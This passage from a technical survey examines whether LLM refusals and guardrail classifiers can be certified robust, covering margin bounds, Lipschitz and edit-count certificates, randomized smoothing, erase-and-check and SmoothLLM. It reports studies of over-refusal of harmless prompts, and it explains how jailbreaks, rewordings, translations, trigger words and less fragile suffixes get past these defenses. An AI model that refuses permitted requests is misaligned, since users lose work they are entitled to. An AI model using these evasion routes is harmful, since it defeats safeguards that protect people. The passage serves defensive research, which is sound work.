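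When only the spectral norms are limited, Sakai and Imaizumi's complexity term is about N√L/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms, where N is the hidden dimension, L is the number of layers and n is the number of independent training examples. For 32 layers and N = 4,096, this drops below 1 only with more than 500 million examples. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the bounds to be vacuous for the models they examined, and their simplified Transformer omits several standard components.

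Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, bound how much worse a trained model does than the best one in its class. Their bound shrinks faster as the data grows and allows inputs of unlimited size. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) gives a bound that uses neither margins nor limits on the weights. This bound scales with the square of the input length divided by √n, so even for prompts of 100 tokens the main factor drops below 1 only with more than 100 million examples. Neither this bound nor Sakai and Imaizumi's would give a useful guarantee for a model trained on tens of thousands of safety examples.

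### Does the gap meet the conditions?

The theorem assumes that every input has a correct answer. For refusal, we can label harmful prompts +1 and harmless prompts −1, so the margin is the label times the gap. Suppose a model has a gap of 4 on a harmful prompt and −3 on a harmless one, which gives margins of 4 and 3. If training adds 5 to every gap, the margins become 9 and −2, and the model now leans towards refusing the harmless prompt. Measuring the gap only on harmful prompts would show the improvement but miss this error.

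The gap also covers only part of the decision, because the next token may be in neither word list and a reply can help with part of a request. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem allows many classes, so each token could in principle be its own class. But "Sorry" and "I" would then be separate classes, although both often open a refusal. Treating the sign of the gap as the decision avoids this problem, but the bound would then apply to the sign and not to the finished reply, which can be a refusal even when the sign indicates compliance.

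Normalization is a bigger obstacle. Dividing every logit by a temperature of 4 divides the gap between two tokens by 4, but greedy decoding still picks the same token. A developer could build this change into the model by dividing its last weight matrix by 4, and no test of greedy replies would detect it. The spectral norm of that matrix would also fall by a factor of 4, so the normalized margin would stay the same.

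When replies are sampled, changing the gap changes the odds between the two tokens. The raw gap is therefore informative about those odds at a given temperature, but its size doesn't show how well the decision will generalize.

Changing the temperature can reverse the sign of a log-sum-exp gap. Suppose one refusal token has a logit of 3 and two compliance tokens have logits of 2.5 each. The two compliance tokens are together more likely than the refusal token, so the gap is negative, at −0.19. Halving the temperature doubles the logits to 6 and 5 and changes the gap to +0.31, although greedy decoding picks the refusal token at both temperatures.

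The gaps that Li and Liu measured are raw scores. Park and colleagues' comparison with reference prompts cancels the temperature, because it divides one score difference by another. But it doesn't include a measure of the network's complexity, so it can't replace Λ or spectral complexity in a bound.

The theorem also requires the training examples to be drawn independently from one distribution. If a safety data set of 10,000 prompts consists of 500 requests in 20 wordings each, it is closer to 500 independent examples than to 10,000. With n = 500, the complexity term in the linear example rises from 0.2 to about 0.9. The prompts people send after release may come from a different distribution than those in training, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

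With a fresh random sample of real requests, researchers could estimate the refusal rate without a margin bound. For 520 independent prompts, the number in AdvBench, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured refusal rate within 6 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability, whatever the margins. AdvBench isn't a random sample of what users ask, so this guarantee doesn't apply when its refusal rate is used to estimate the rate in real use.

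### Average error and chosen prompts

Even a tight bound that met every condition would limit only the average error over a distribution. But an attacker chooses prompts and can keep searching until one works. If a model wrongly complies with 1% of a million equally likely harmful prompts, the attacker can succeed with any of 10,000.

The average compliance rate limits the success of an attacker who stays close to the original distribution. Suppose the model complies with 0.1% of harmful prompts on average. If no prompt is more than 100 times as common among the attacker's prompts as in the original distribution, at most 10% of the attacks succeed. At 1,000 times, the limit is 100%, which gives no protection. An attacker who reuses one successful prompt far exceeds both ratios.

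Attackers can also use text that the distribution almost never produces. A vocabulary of 65,029 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁸ sequences of ten tokens. Nearly all of these have negligible probability in any collection of real requests, so the model could comply with a vast number of them without much change in its average error. Adding known attacks to the training data gives a bound for a new mixture of prompts, but attackers can then switch to different attacks.

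In the linear case, a margin also protects against small deliberate changes to the input. If an example has a margin of at least γ, no change shorter than γ/Λ can flip the decision. In the earlier example, where inputs are up to 10 units long, this distance is 1. Examples with smaller margins don't have this guarantee, and an attacker can make a larger change.

Deep networks can be accurate on average and still be fragile. Jiang and colleagues note that slightly altered images fool image classifiers at very high rates, although such networks do well on ordinary test images. Nagarajan and Kolter describe networks whose decision boundaries are simple on a large scale but have "microscopic complexities". Random test examples rarely land near these complexities, but an attacker can search for them.

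### Bounds for preference learning

Generalization bounds for preference training limit how often a model ranks two answers in the wrong order. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. It sets the weaker preference's current reward margin as a target for the stronger one to exceed.

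Their theorem covers a simpler setting, in which the difference in reward between two answers is w·ψ, a linear function of a vector ψ that describes how the answers differ. Each training pair i has its own positive target margin mᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

chance of ranking a new pair wrongly ≤ (training loss)/ln 2 + (2ΛR/n)·√(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

Λ and R limit the lengths of w and ψ. The training loss is a logistic loss that is small when the reward differences exceed their targets. If every target equals γ, the complexity term becomes 2RΛ/(γ√n), as in the standard bound. A few small targets can raise this term considerably. With the earlier values of R, Λ and n, the term is 0.2 when every target equals 1, and it rises to 0.45 when the targets of just 1% of the pairs are lowered to 0.05.

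Chittepu and colleagues offer the theorem as intuition, because their method breaks its assumptions. The target margins change during training and can be zero. The examples also aren't independent, because the same preferences appear in several comparisons.

Their experiments also show why ranking accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. They compared two ways of choosing which preferences to pair, random and iterative sampling. The complexity term favours random sampling, which includes fewer weak preferences. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, iterative sampling ranked 80.0% of held-out pairs from the same data set correctly, against 71.1% for random sampling. Yet an automated judge preferred the random-sampling model's answers to those of ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for iterative sampling.

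Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO without assuming that rewards are linear. They study contextual preference accuracy, which is how often training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Their first result links this accuracy to the excess loss, meaning the amount by which the DPO loss exceeds the lowest value that any predictor could reach:

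shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

An excess loss of 0.02, for example, means that the accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the best possible.

Part of the excess loss can remain however large the network is. DPO gives each answer a single score and predicts preferences from differences between scores. If the log-odds of preferring A to B are 1, and those of preferring B to C are also 1, the log-odds of preferring A to C must be 2, which is a preference of 88%. If people prefer A to C only 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, and no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though people still rank A above B and B above C. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch with a quantity they call triangle-curl, computed by adding the log-odds around each triangle of answers, squaring the sum and averaging over triangles.

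Their bound for a finite training set limits the excess loss to the sum of four terms: the network's error in approximating the best scores, 1/24 of the triangle-curl, a Rademacher complexity term, and a confidence term that shrinks as 1/√n. A larger network can reduce the approximation error but may increase the complexity term. In the three-answer example, the sum around the triangle is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If every triangle had a mismatch of this size, the triangle-curl would be 1, and the curl term alone would allow a shortfall of up to 29 percentage points.

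Like the reward margin, contextual preference accuracy measures only change from the reference model, so it can be high while harmful answers are still more likely than refusals. Wills and colleagues add that both answers can lose probability even when their ratio shifts in favor of the preferred answer, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. Both theorems also apply to new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. A jailbreak can use a prompt that this source would almost never produce, and its success depends on how likely the model is to comply, which neither theorem bounds.

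## How much can a prompt change before a refusal flips?

If we know how fast a model's scores can change, we can convert a gap in scores into a distance. Suppose the model's refusal–compliance gap on some prompt is Δ, and moving the input by one unit changes the gap by at most L, known as a Lipschitz constant. A move of length d then lowers the gap by at most L·d, so the gap stays positive as long as d is less than Δ/L. The distance Δ/L is called a certified radius, because we can prove that no smaller change flips the refusal.

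For a linear classifier, L is the length of the weight vector, so the radius equals the geometric margin. In a deep network, the radius is usually smaller than the true distance to the boundary, because the score rarely falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary.

### From a gap to a radius

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. It needs a limit on the slope only near the input. We choose a distance R, find the steepest slope of the score difference within R, and certify R or Δ divided by that slope, whichever is smaller. Suppose Δ is 10 and the steepest slope is 4 within a distance of 1, 5 within 2, and 10 within 3. These choices of R certify distances of 1, 2 and 1, so the largest of the three is 2.

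The local slope matters because an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat inside each class and steep at the border. A single slope limit for the whole input space must be high enough for the steep parts, so it is too high for inputs far from the border. Hein and Andriushchenko found local limits up to 8 times smaller than the global ones in their experiments, but they worked out these limits only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer.

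Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, extended the idea to large image classifiers by using a global constant, L, which limits how far the whole vector of logits can move per unit of change in the input. One logit can fall while another rises, so their difference can change by up to √2·L per unit, and a gap of Δ certifies a radius of Δ/(√2·L). They calculated L by multiplying the constants of the network's layers. In an ordinarily trained network, this product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, so most of the certificate's weakness came from the multiplication. They then trained networks to keep the correct class's logit above every other by at least √2·L times a chosen radius, which made the certified radii much larger.

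Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a controlled L, that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than one built to keep L small and still lose it after a much smaller change to its input. They also stress that a certificate proves that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a model complies with a harmful request by a wide margin, its compliance can therefore be certified as stable.

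### Counting edits

Prompts are made of separate tokens, so we can measure a change by counting edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one token. If the gap starts at Δ and no single edit can move it by more than c, a flip takes at least Δ/c edits. With Δ = 12 and c = 2.5, four edits can lower the gap by at most 10, so a flip takes at least five.

The value of c must hold for every token in every position and context, including contexts that earlier edits create. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 edits, which move the gap by 0.5 on average and never by more than 2.5. An untested edit could still move it by 12, so the sample can't establish the minimum number of edits. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 65,029 allows about 1.3 million single-token replacements, few enough to test them all on a small model. But there are about 800 billion ways to replace two tokens, and two edits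 can have a large combined effect even when each has little effect alone.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculated a true worst case for how character edits affect small convolutional text classifiers, which read text through short overlapping windows. Their constant is the largest change that one edit can make to the input vectors, multiplied by the most that each later layer can amplify it. Dividing the margin by this constant and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the decision.

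Even with training designed to keep the constant at 1, the guarantees covered only small edits. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, 38.80% of test texts were classified correctly and provably kept that classification under any one-character edit. For two edits, the figure was 13.93%.

### Why transformers are hard to certify

The transformers behind language models have no finite Lipschitz constant L over all possible inputs. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it attends to, with weights from a softmax over dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the output of such a layer can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes.

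Their argument works even when each token is a single number. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 10 and −10, and all the layer's weights are 1. The first token has a dot product of 0 with every token, so it attends to all of them equally and its output is their average, 0. If the first token increases slightly, its attention shifts towards 10 and away from −10, and its output rises 67 times as much as the token does. If the other two values are 100 and −100, the output rises about 6,667 times as much. This factor grows without limit as the other two values move further apart.

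*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that real prompts use a finite vocabulary, so their input vectors are bounded. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set. The difficulty is the constant's size, since the known bounds on it grow with the length of the text and the size of the input vectors, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field. Kim and colleagues proposed computing attention from distances instead of dot products, which gives a finite constant for inputs of any size, but their bound still grows with the length of the text.

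In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture and capped the weight matrices throughout training. The table shows their results for 145-million-parameter models trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Proven limit on L | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
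| Tight cap on weights | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Looser cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Loosest cap | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Ordinary baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The constrained model needed four times as much training text to match the baseline, and its proven bound on L was 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful for certification. Li and Liu measured a median gap of 12.7 in an aligned Llama model, and for a gap of that size the bound would certify a radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. A certificate has to use the proven bound, although the true constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

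A small transformer with L below 2 reached 60% accuracy on an easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text. A low L helps only if the gaps stay wide, and scaling down a model's logits shrinks both. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied the smaller problem of how far a change in the input can move the output of one attention head, such as the head's direct contribution to the difference between two logits. If the token doing the attending can vary within a box along with the others, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known method solves every case efficiently. An efficient exact solution exists if the tokens can change only to substitutes on a fixed list, which suits text better than a box does.

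Ataei also developed an approximate certificate for the general problem and tested it on every attention head of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The certificate's limits were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of linear bound propagation, a standard method that bounds a network one operation at a time. A certificate for a whole prompt would have to account for a change's effect through all 144 heads and the other layers between them.

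### Certifying a guardrail classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoided this problem by leaving the transformer out of the proof. They built three guardrail classifiers (separate models that flag harmful text) from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The proof covers only the last step, in which a linear layer turns the final hidden state into a score and a sigmoid maps that score to a number between 0 and 1.

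They tried to certify a box-shaped region in the space of hidden states. They ran 10,000 harmful prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, through each classifier, then rotated the axes so that a box would fit tightly around the resulting hidden states. In another version, they drew separate boxes around clusters of prompts. If the whole box scores above the threshold, the classifier flags every hidden state inside it.

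A linear score is lowest at a corner of the box, so checking the whole box takes one calculation. Suppose the score is 2h₁ − h₂, with h₁ between 1 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 4. The lowest score is 2·1 − 4 = −2, or 0.12 after the sigmoid. The centre of the box scores 2, or 0.88 after the sigmoid, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the centre but not this corner.

Every box failed this check, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds the team tried. No one can turn a failing corner back into text, so it might not correspond to any possible prompt. But some of the harmful prompts used to build the boxes scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds, so a single box around all the prompts was bound to fail. For that box, the proof adds little to the observation that the classifiers miss some harmful prompts. The boxes also describe harm poorly. The single box for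 Llama contained only 23 of 100 new harmful prompts.

A second method gave graded results. Kezins and colleagues fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the hidden states of the harmful prompts and calculated what they call coverage, the share of the probability that lies above the threshold. The balanced threshold trades off missed harmful prompts against false alarms, while the cautious one is low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts in a separate test.

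| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold | Coverage, cautious threshold | Harmful test prompts caught, balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86% |

Coverage doesn't match the classifiers' performance. GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the balanced threshold but caught the fewest harmful prompts, while Llama caught them all with a coverage of 80% (its two thresholds are the same). Coverage describes the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real hidden states. For Llama, the fit ignored correlations between dimensions. BERT's coverage rose to 100% at the cautious threshold, but it also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts, up from 6.

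### How often rewording changes the decision

Researchers can also test refusals without a proof, by rewording requests and checking whether the model's response changes. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied over-refusal by generating five rewordings of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones. Automatic filters removed rewordings that strayed too far in meaning or barely changed the text, leaving about 10,000 prompts. The nine models tested refused between 1.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 62.2% (Llama 2 13B) of them.

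Their main measure, the confusion rate, compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. The score for each comparison combines differences in the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them), the tokens' probabilities and the model's overall uncertainty about the text. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score is at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. The five accepted prompts can be versions of other requests, so the rate isn't a count of flips.

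Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted changes in outcome for harmful requests in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They gave 370 requests to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the original English and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a translation, a mixture of two languages and an indirect question. Another model judged whether each reply gave usable harmful content, and its judgments agreed well with a human annotator's.

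Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Random variation doesn't explain this, because none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe when the team sent the original wording five times to two of the models at temperature 0. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and when an individual form had a statistically significant effect, it usually reduced unsafe replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 14.9% of the original requests, and to 27.8% in at least one of the five forms.

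Safe replies here include harmless answers as well as refusals, so these figures only approximate the share of refusals that flipped. In a parallel test with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, 6% to 18% flipped the other way, from an answer in the original wording to a refusal in another form. Neither study measured the gap, so it is unknown whether the requests that flipped were the ones with small gaps.

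### Distance in text and distance in meaning

Translating a request can replace every token and keep its meaning. Changing one word can reverse what a model should do, as in "How do I kill this process?" and "How do I kill this neighbour?" Kezins and colleagues say that defining a practical and meaningful notion of nearness between token sequences is an open problem.

Such pairs also limit what counting edits can certify. Suppose a model correctly refuses the second question with a gap of 12 and answers the first with a gap of −12. One edit then moves the gap by 24, so any c that holds in all contexts is at least 24. For every prompt with a gap below 24, Δ/c is less than 1, and the certificate doesn't rule out a flip after one edit. The better a model separates such pairs, the larger c has to be. A useful certificate would need a limit that applies only around one prompt, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's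 theorem, and the region it covers would have to exclude edits that change the right answer.

Measuring distance between embeddings has a different weakness, which is that the certified radius may be too small to include any other token. If the nearest other token is 1 unit away and the radius is 0.3, the certificate covers no token replacements, only vectors that correspond to no text. Similarity between whole prompts is also a rough guide, since Anonto and colleagues found that their confusion scores varied widely even among prompts with a similarity of 0.9 to 1.0. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, grades rewordings by content instead. Rewordings at the first level keep every entity, event and action, those at the second may drop one, and those at the third may drop any number. This is closer to measuring meaning, but three levels are too coarse to define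 a slope.

Guard models can give very different safety scores to replies that mean the same thing. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had six guard models rate the safety of chatbot replies from 0 to 1, then reworded the replies without changing their meaning. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, although both are refusals. Depending on the model, between 35.7% and 75% of replies that scored at most 0.25 crossed the threshold of 0.5 in at least one rewording, compared with fewer than 1% of replies that scored at least 0.75.

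Both groups start at least 0.25 from the threshold, so the margin alone doesn't explain the difference, though the safe scores may cluster closer to 1. Pinneri and Louizos then trained each model to give all rewordings of a reply a similar score. The models' average flip rates across the score ranges fell from 27.9–50.9% to 6.5–24.7%. The gains carried over unevenly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. In the larger Granite Guardian model, the flip rate for confidently safe replies in these styles rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

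## What do randomized-smoothing certificates guarantee?

Randomized smoothing gives a certified radius without requiring a limit on how fast the model's scores can change. The system runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and decides by vote. Two similar inputs produce largely the same range of copies, so their votes can't differ by much, however erratic the model is.

### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

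The best-known version comes from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, classify the noisy copy, and repeat this many times. The class with the most votes wins. If p_A is the winner's share of the votes over all possible noisy copies and p_B is the runner-up's share, no change to the image shorter than R can alter the result, where

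R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, such as "refuse" and "comply", the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive the same result by looking for the worst classifier that fits the observed votes. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the worst classifier makes its mistakes where noise around the new input is most likely to land relative to noise around the old one. For Gaussian noise, these mistakes all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and the winner's vote share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to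 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Because such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

### Hiding tokens

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text, because adding a little noise to a word doesn't produce another word. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide parts of the input instead. They worked with images, keeping k randomly chosen pixels in each copy and blanking out the rest, but the same argument applies to tokens.

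Suppose an attacker replaces d of the n tokens in a prompt. A copy that keeps none of those d positions is identical for the original prompt and the altered one, so the model gives it the same answer. Only the other copies can change their votes, and their share is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If more than ½ + Δ of the copies of the original prompt lead to a refusal, more than half of the copies of any altered prompt do too.

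The table works this out for a 100-token prompt when each copy keeps 10 tokens.

| Tokens replaced | Share of copies with a replaced token | Refusal share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | above 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.273 | above 0.773 |
| 5 | 0.416 | above 0.916 |
| 6 | 0.478 | above 0.978 |
| 7 | 0.533 | above 1.033 (impossible) |

Even a model that refuses every randomized copy of a prompt gets a certificate for at most six word replacements. A better proof couldn't raise this limit, because seven replacements are enough to defeat some of these models. If a model refuses everything except text containing one trigger word, an attacker who puts that word in seven places wins 53.3% of the votes.

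The margin in this certificate is a difference between vote shares, not between logits. Under greedy decoding, a copy counts as one refusal whether the refusal token leads by 0.1 points or by 10. Doubling every logit therefore leaves the certified radius unchanged, so the certificate avoids the scale problem that affects the refusal–compliance gap. But a wide gap on the full prompt doesn't guarantee a large radius. The refusal token could lead by 12 points on the full prompt while the model refuses only 55% of the 10-token fragments, too few to certify a single replacement.

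There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 tokens out of 100, so in practice the system samples copies and uses a lower confidence limit on the share of all copies that lead to refusals. If 100 sampled copies all lead to refusals, that share is at least 0.955 with 99% confidence. This is high enough to certify the refusal against five token replacements but not six, which would take 205 sampled copies that all lead to refusals.

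Keeping fewer tokens raises the maximum radius. The maximum is 12 replacements when 5 of 100 tokens are kept, and zero when 50 are kept, because a single replaced token then appears in half of the copies. But keeping fewer tokens also gives the model less information. Levine and Feizi kept 45 of 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, classified about 97% of the images correctly, and certified more than half of them against changes to any eight pixels. When they kept only 5 pixels, accuracy was about 32%. Ten tokens from a request may give the model even less information about what the user wants.

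### Training a model to read fragments

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with training in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their stratified ablation keeps the system prompt and chat template intact and hides tokens only in the user's message, by preventing the model from attending to them. They then fine-tune Llama-3-8B on safety prompts with randomly hidden tokens, so that it learns to recognize a harmful request from part of its text. They call this noise-augmented alignment tuning.

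With 70% of the tokens kept, the success rate of one strong attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model. The 94.1% figure is doubtful because the paper's stated measure of harmless performance is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and another table in the paper lists MMLU accuracy as 67.9% for the same setting.

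More seriously, Cheng and colleagues' proof doesn't support the average certified radius of 14.6 replaced tokens that they report at this setting. The proof requires the refusal share to exceed the compliance share by more than 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of copies without a replaced token. The theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ instead, which is always smaller.

For example, the trigger-word model refuses every copy of the original prompt, so refusal leads by 1. When copies keep 70% of the tokens, one replaced token appears in 70% of them, and ρ is 0.3. The algorithm requires a lead of more than 0.4, so it certifies the refusal, yet an attacker who replaces one token with the trigger word wins 70% of the votes. The condition in the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4. Since a lead cannot exceed 1, no replacement can be certified at this setting. Even the algorithm's mistaken condition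 allows at most seven replacements with the team's 100,000 samples.

The drop in attack success is still evidence that the tuned model resists the tested attacks. A valid certificate would require keeping far fewer tokens. Keeping 30% would cover one replaced token, and keeping 10% would cover at most six. The model's MMLU accuracy was 56.1% at 30% and 34.2% at 10%, compared with 25% for guessing.

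### Erasing added text

A different certificate, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), covers attacks that only add text to a harmful request. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, runs a guardrail classifier on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and flags the prompt if the classifier flags any of them.

Suppose the filter flags a 12-token request, and an attacker adds five tokens to the end. When the procedure erases the last five tokens, it recovers the original request, which the filter flags. This works for any added tokens, up to the maximum number the procedure erases. The guarantee doesn't depend on a vote or a margin, so a request that the filter only just flags gets the same guarantee as one it flags with near certainty.

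The share of harmful requests with a certificate equals the share that the filter catches when there is no attack. This was 92% of 520 AdvBench prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% of 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task. Each additional check makes the procedure more likely to block a harmless prompt by mistake. When it erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it still passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

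The certificate can also cover text inserted as a block in the middle of the request, or as single tokens scattered through it. The procedure then has to try erasing a block at every position, or every combination of scattered tokens. A 30-token prompt has about 768,000 combinations of up to six tokens to erase.

### Certifying a detector with a very low threshold

Chen and colleagues certify similar classifiers, which they call safety detectors, against replaced tokens. Their system hides each token with probability β or swaps it for a random one, uses another model to restore readable text, and gives the result to the detector. It repeats this many times and measures the share of copies that the detector flags.

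A copy hides all d replaced tokens with probability β^d. If the detector flags a share p_A of the original prompt's copies, it therefore flags at least p_A − (1 − β^d) of the altered prompt's copies. Chen and colleagues use β = 0.1, which keeps most of each copy readable but leaves a replaced token visible 90% of the time. Even if the detector flags every copy of the original, the guaranteed share after one replacement is only 10%, so a majority vote, which needs more than half, could never give a certificate.

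They therefore flag a prompt if the share of its copies that the detector flags exceeds 0.000046, or about 1 in 22,000. They chose this threshold by testing 100,000 copies of each harmless prompt. When the detector flags none of the copies, the true share for that prompt is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. They note that these tests don't give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate, because they used the same prompts to choose the threshold.

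With the threshold at 0.000046, a detector that flags every masked copy is certified for four replacements, since 0.1⁴ is above the threshold and 0.1⁵ is below it. In tests on 50 AdvBench prompts, the average certified radius with GPT-4o as the detector was 2.02 tokens for random swaps and 2.00 for masking. With Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.54 and 1.82. In the six configurations checked, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero.

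A second test represents attacks at the end of a prompt. The system adds padding after the request, leaves the first 10 tokens alone, and alters everything after them with β = 0.25. For Llama-3-8B, the average radius rises to 6.41 tokens with random swaps. This radius counts replacements inside the padded region, so it doesn't guarantee safety against an attacker who adds six tokens.

### Guarantees that assume something about the attack

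The certificates of Kumar and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues hold for every input in a stated region, however an attacker found it. SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) has a different kind of guarantee. The system makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns one of the answers with the majority label.

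Some attacks append a machine-generated string to a request. Robey and colleagues noticed that these attacks are fragile. For some kinds of alteration, changing 10% of the characters in the string cut attack success to below 1%. Based on this observation, their guarantee makes what they call a "simplifying" assumption that an attack is k-unstable, meaning that it fails whenever at least k characters of the string change and works otherwise.

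Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the original assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters each. Attack success fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but not to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of changed characters. According to this curve, about 1.3% of attacks succeed no matter how many characters change, so no value of k satisfies the assumption.

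Their replacement is a (k, ε)-unstable attack, which succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. If the prompt has m characters, s of them belong to the attack, and each copy changes M characters at random, then the chance α that one copy fails to produce a jailbreak satisfies

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

where i runs from k to the smaller of M and s. The sum is the probability that at least k of the changes land in the attack string. Setting ε = 0 gives the strict assumption.

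In the paper's example, m = 240, s = 100 and M = 24. The fitted curve drops below 5% at k = 6, so the attack counts as (6, 0.05)-unstable. At least six changes land in the string in 97.8% of copies, and multiplying that share by 0.95 gives α ≥ 0.929. With three copies, the majority is safe with probability at least 0.929³ + 3 · 0.929² · 0.071, or about 98.6%.

This guarantee applies only to an attack whose fragility somebody has already measured. An attacker can choose a less fragile one, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that an attack made of meaningful text would need a higher k. They assume that the attacker can't adapt to the altered copies, and they caution that their fitted curves may not carry over to other models or attacks. The vote also depends on the judge, which the formula treats as always correct.

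Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. Their system randomly disrupts characters or words in each copy, then rewrites the copy as normal text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, before the model answers. Their theorem says that a vote among N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy does so with probability

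α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

For ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.89 with 10 copies and 0.62 with 100. The theorem explains why voting helps, but it gives no radius and no protection against an attack that gets through most of the altered copies. Lin and colleagues then assume that α rises at least in proportion to the strength of the disruption. They call the rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change and they need a minimum. An attack that survives disruption would have no such minimum.

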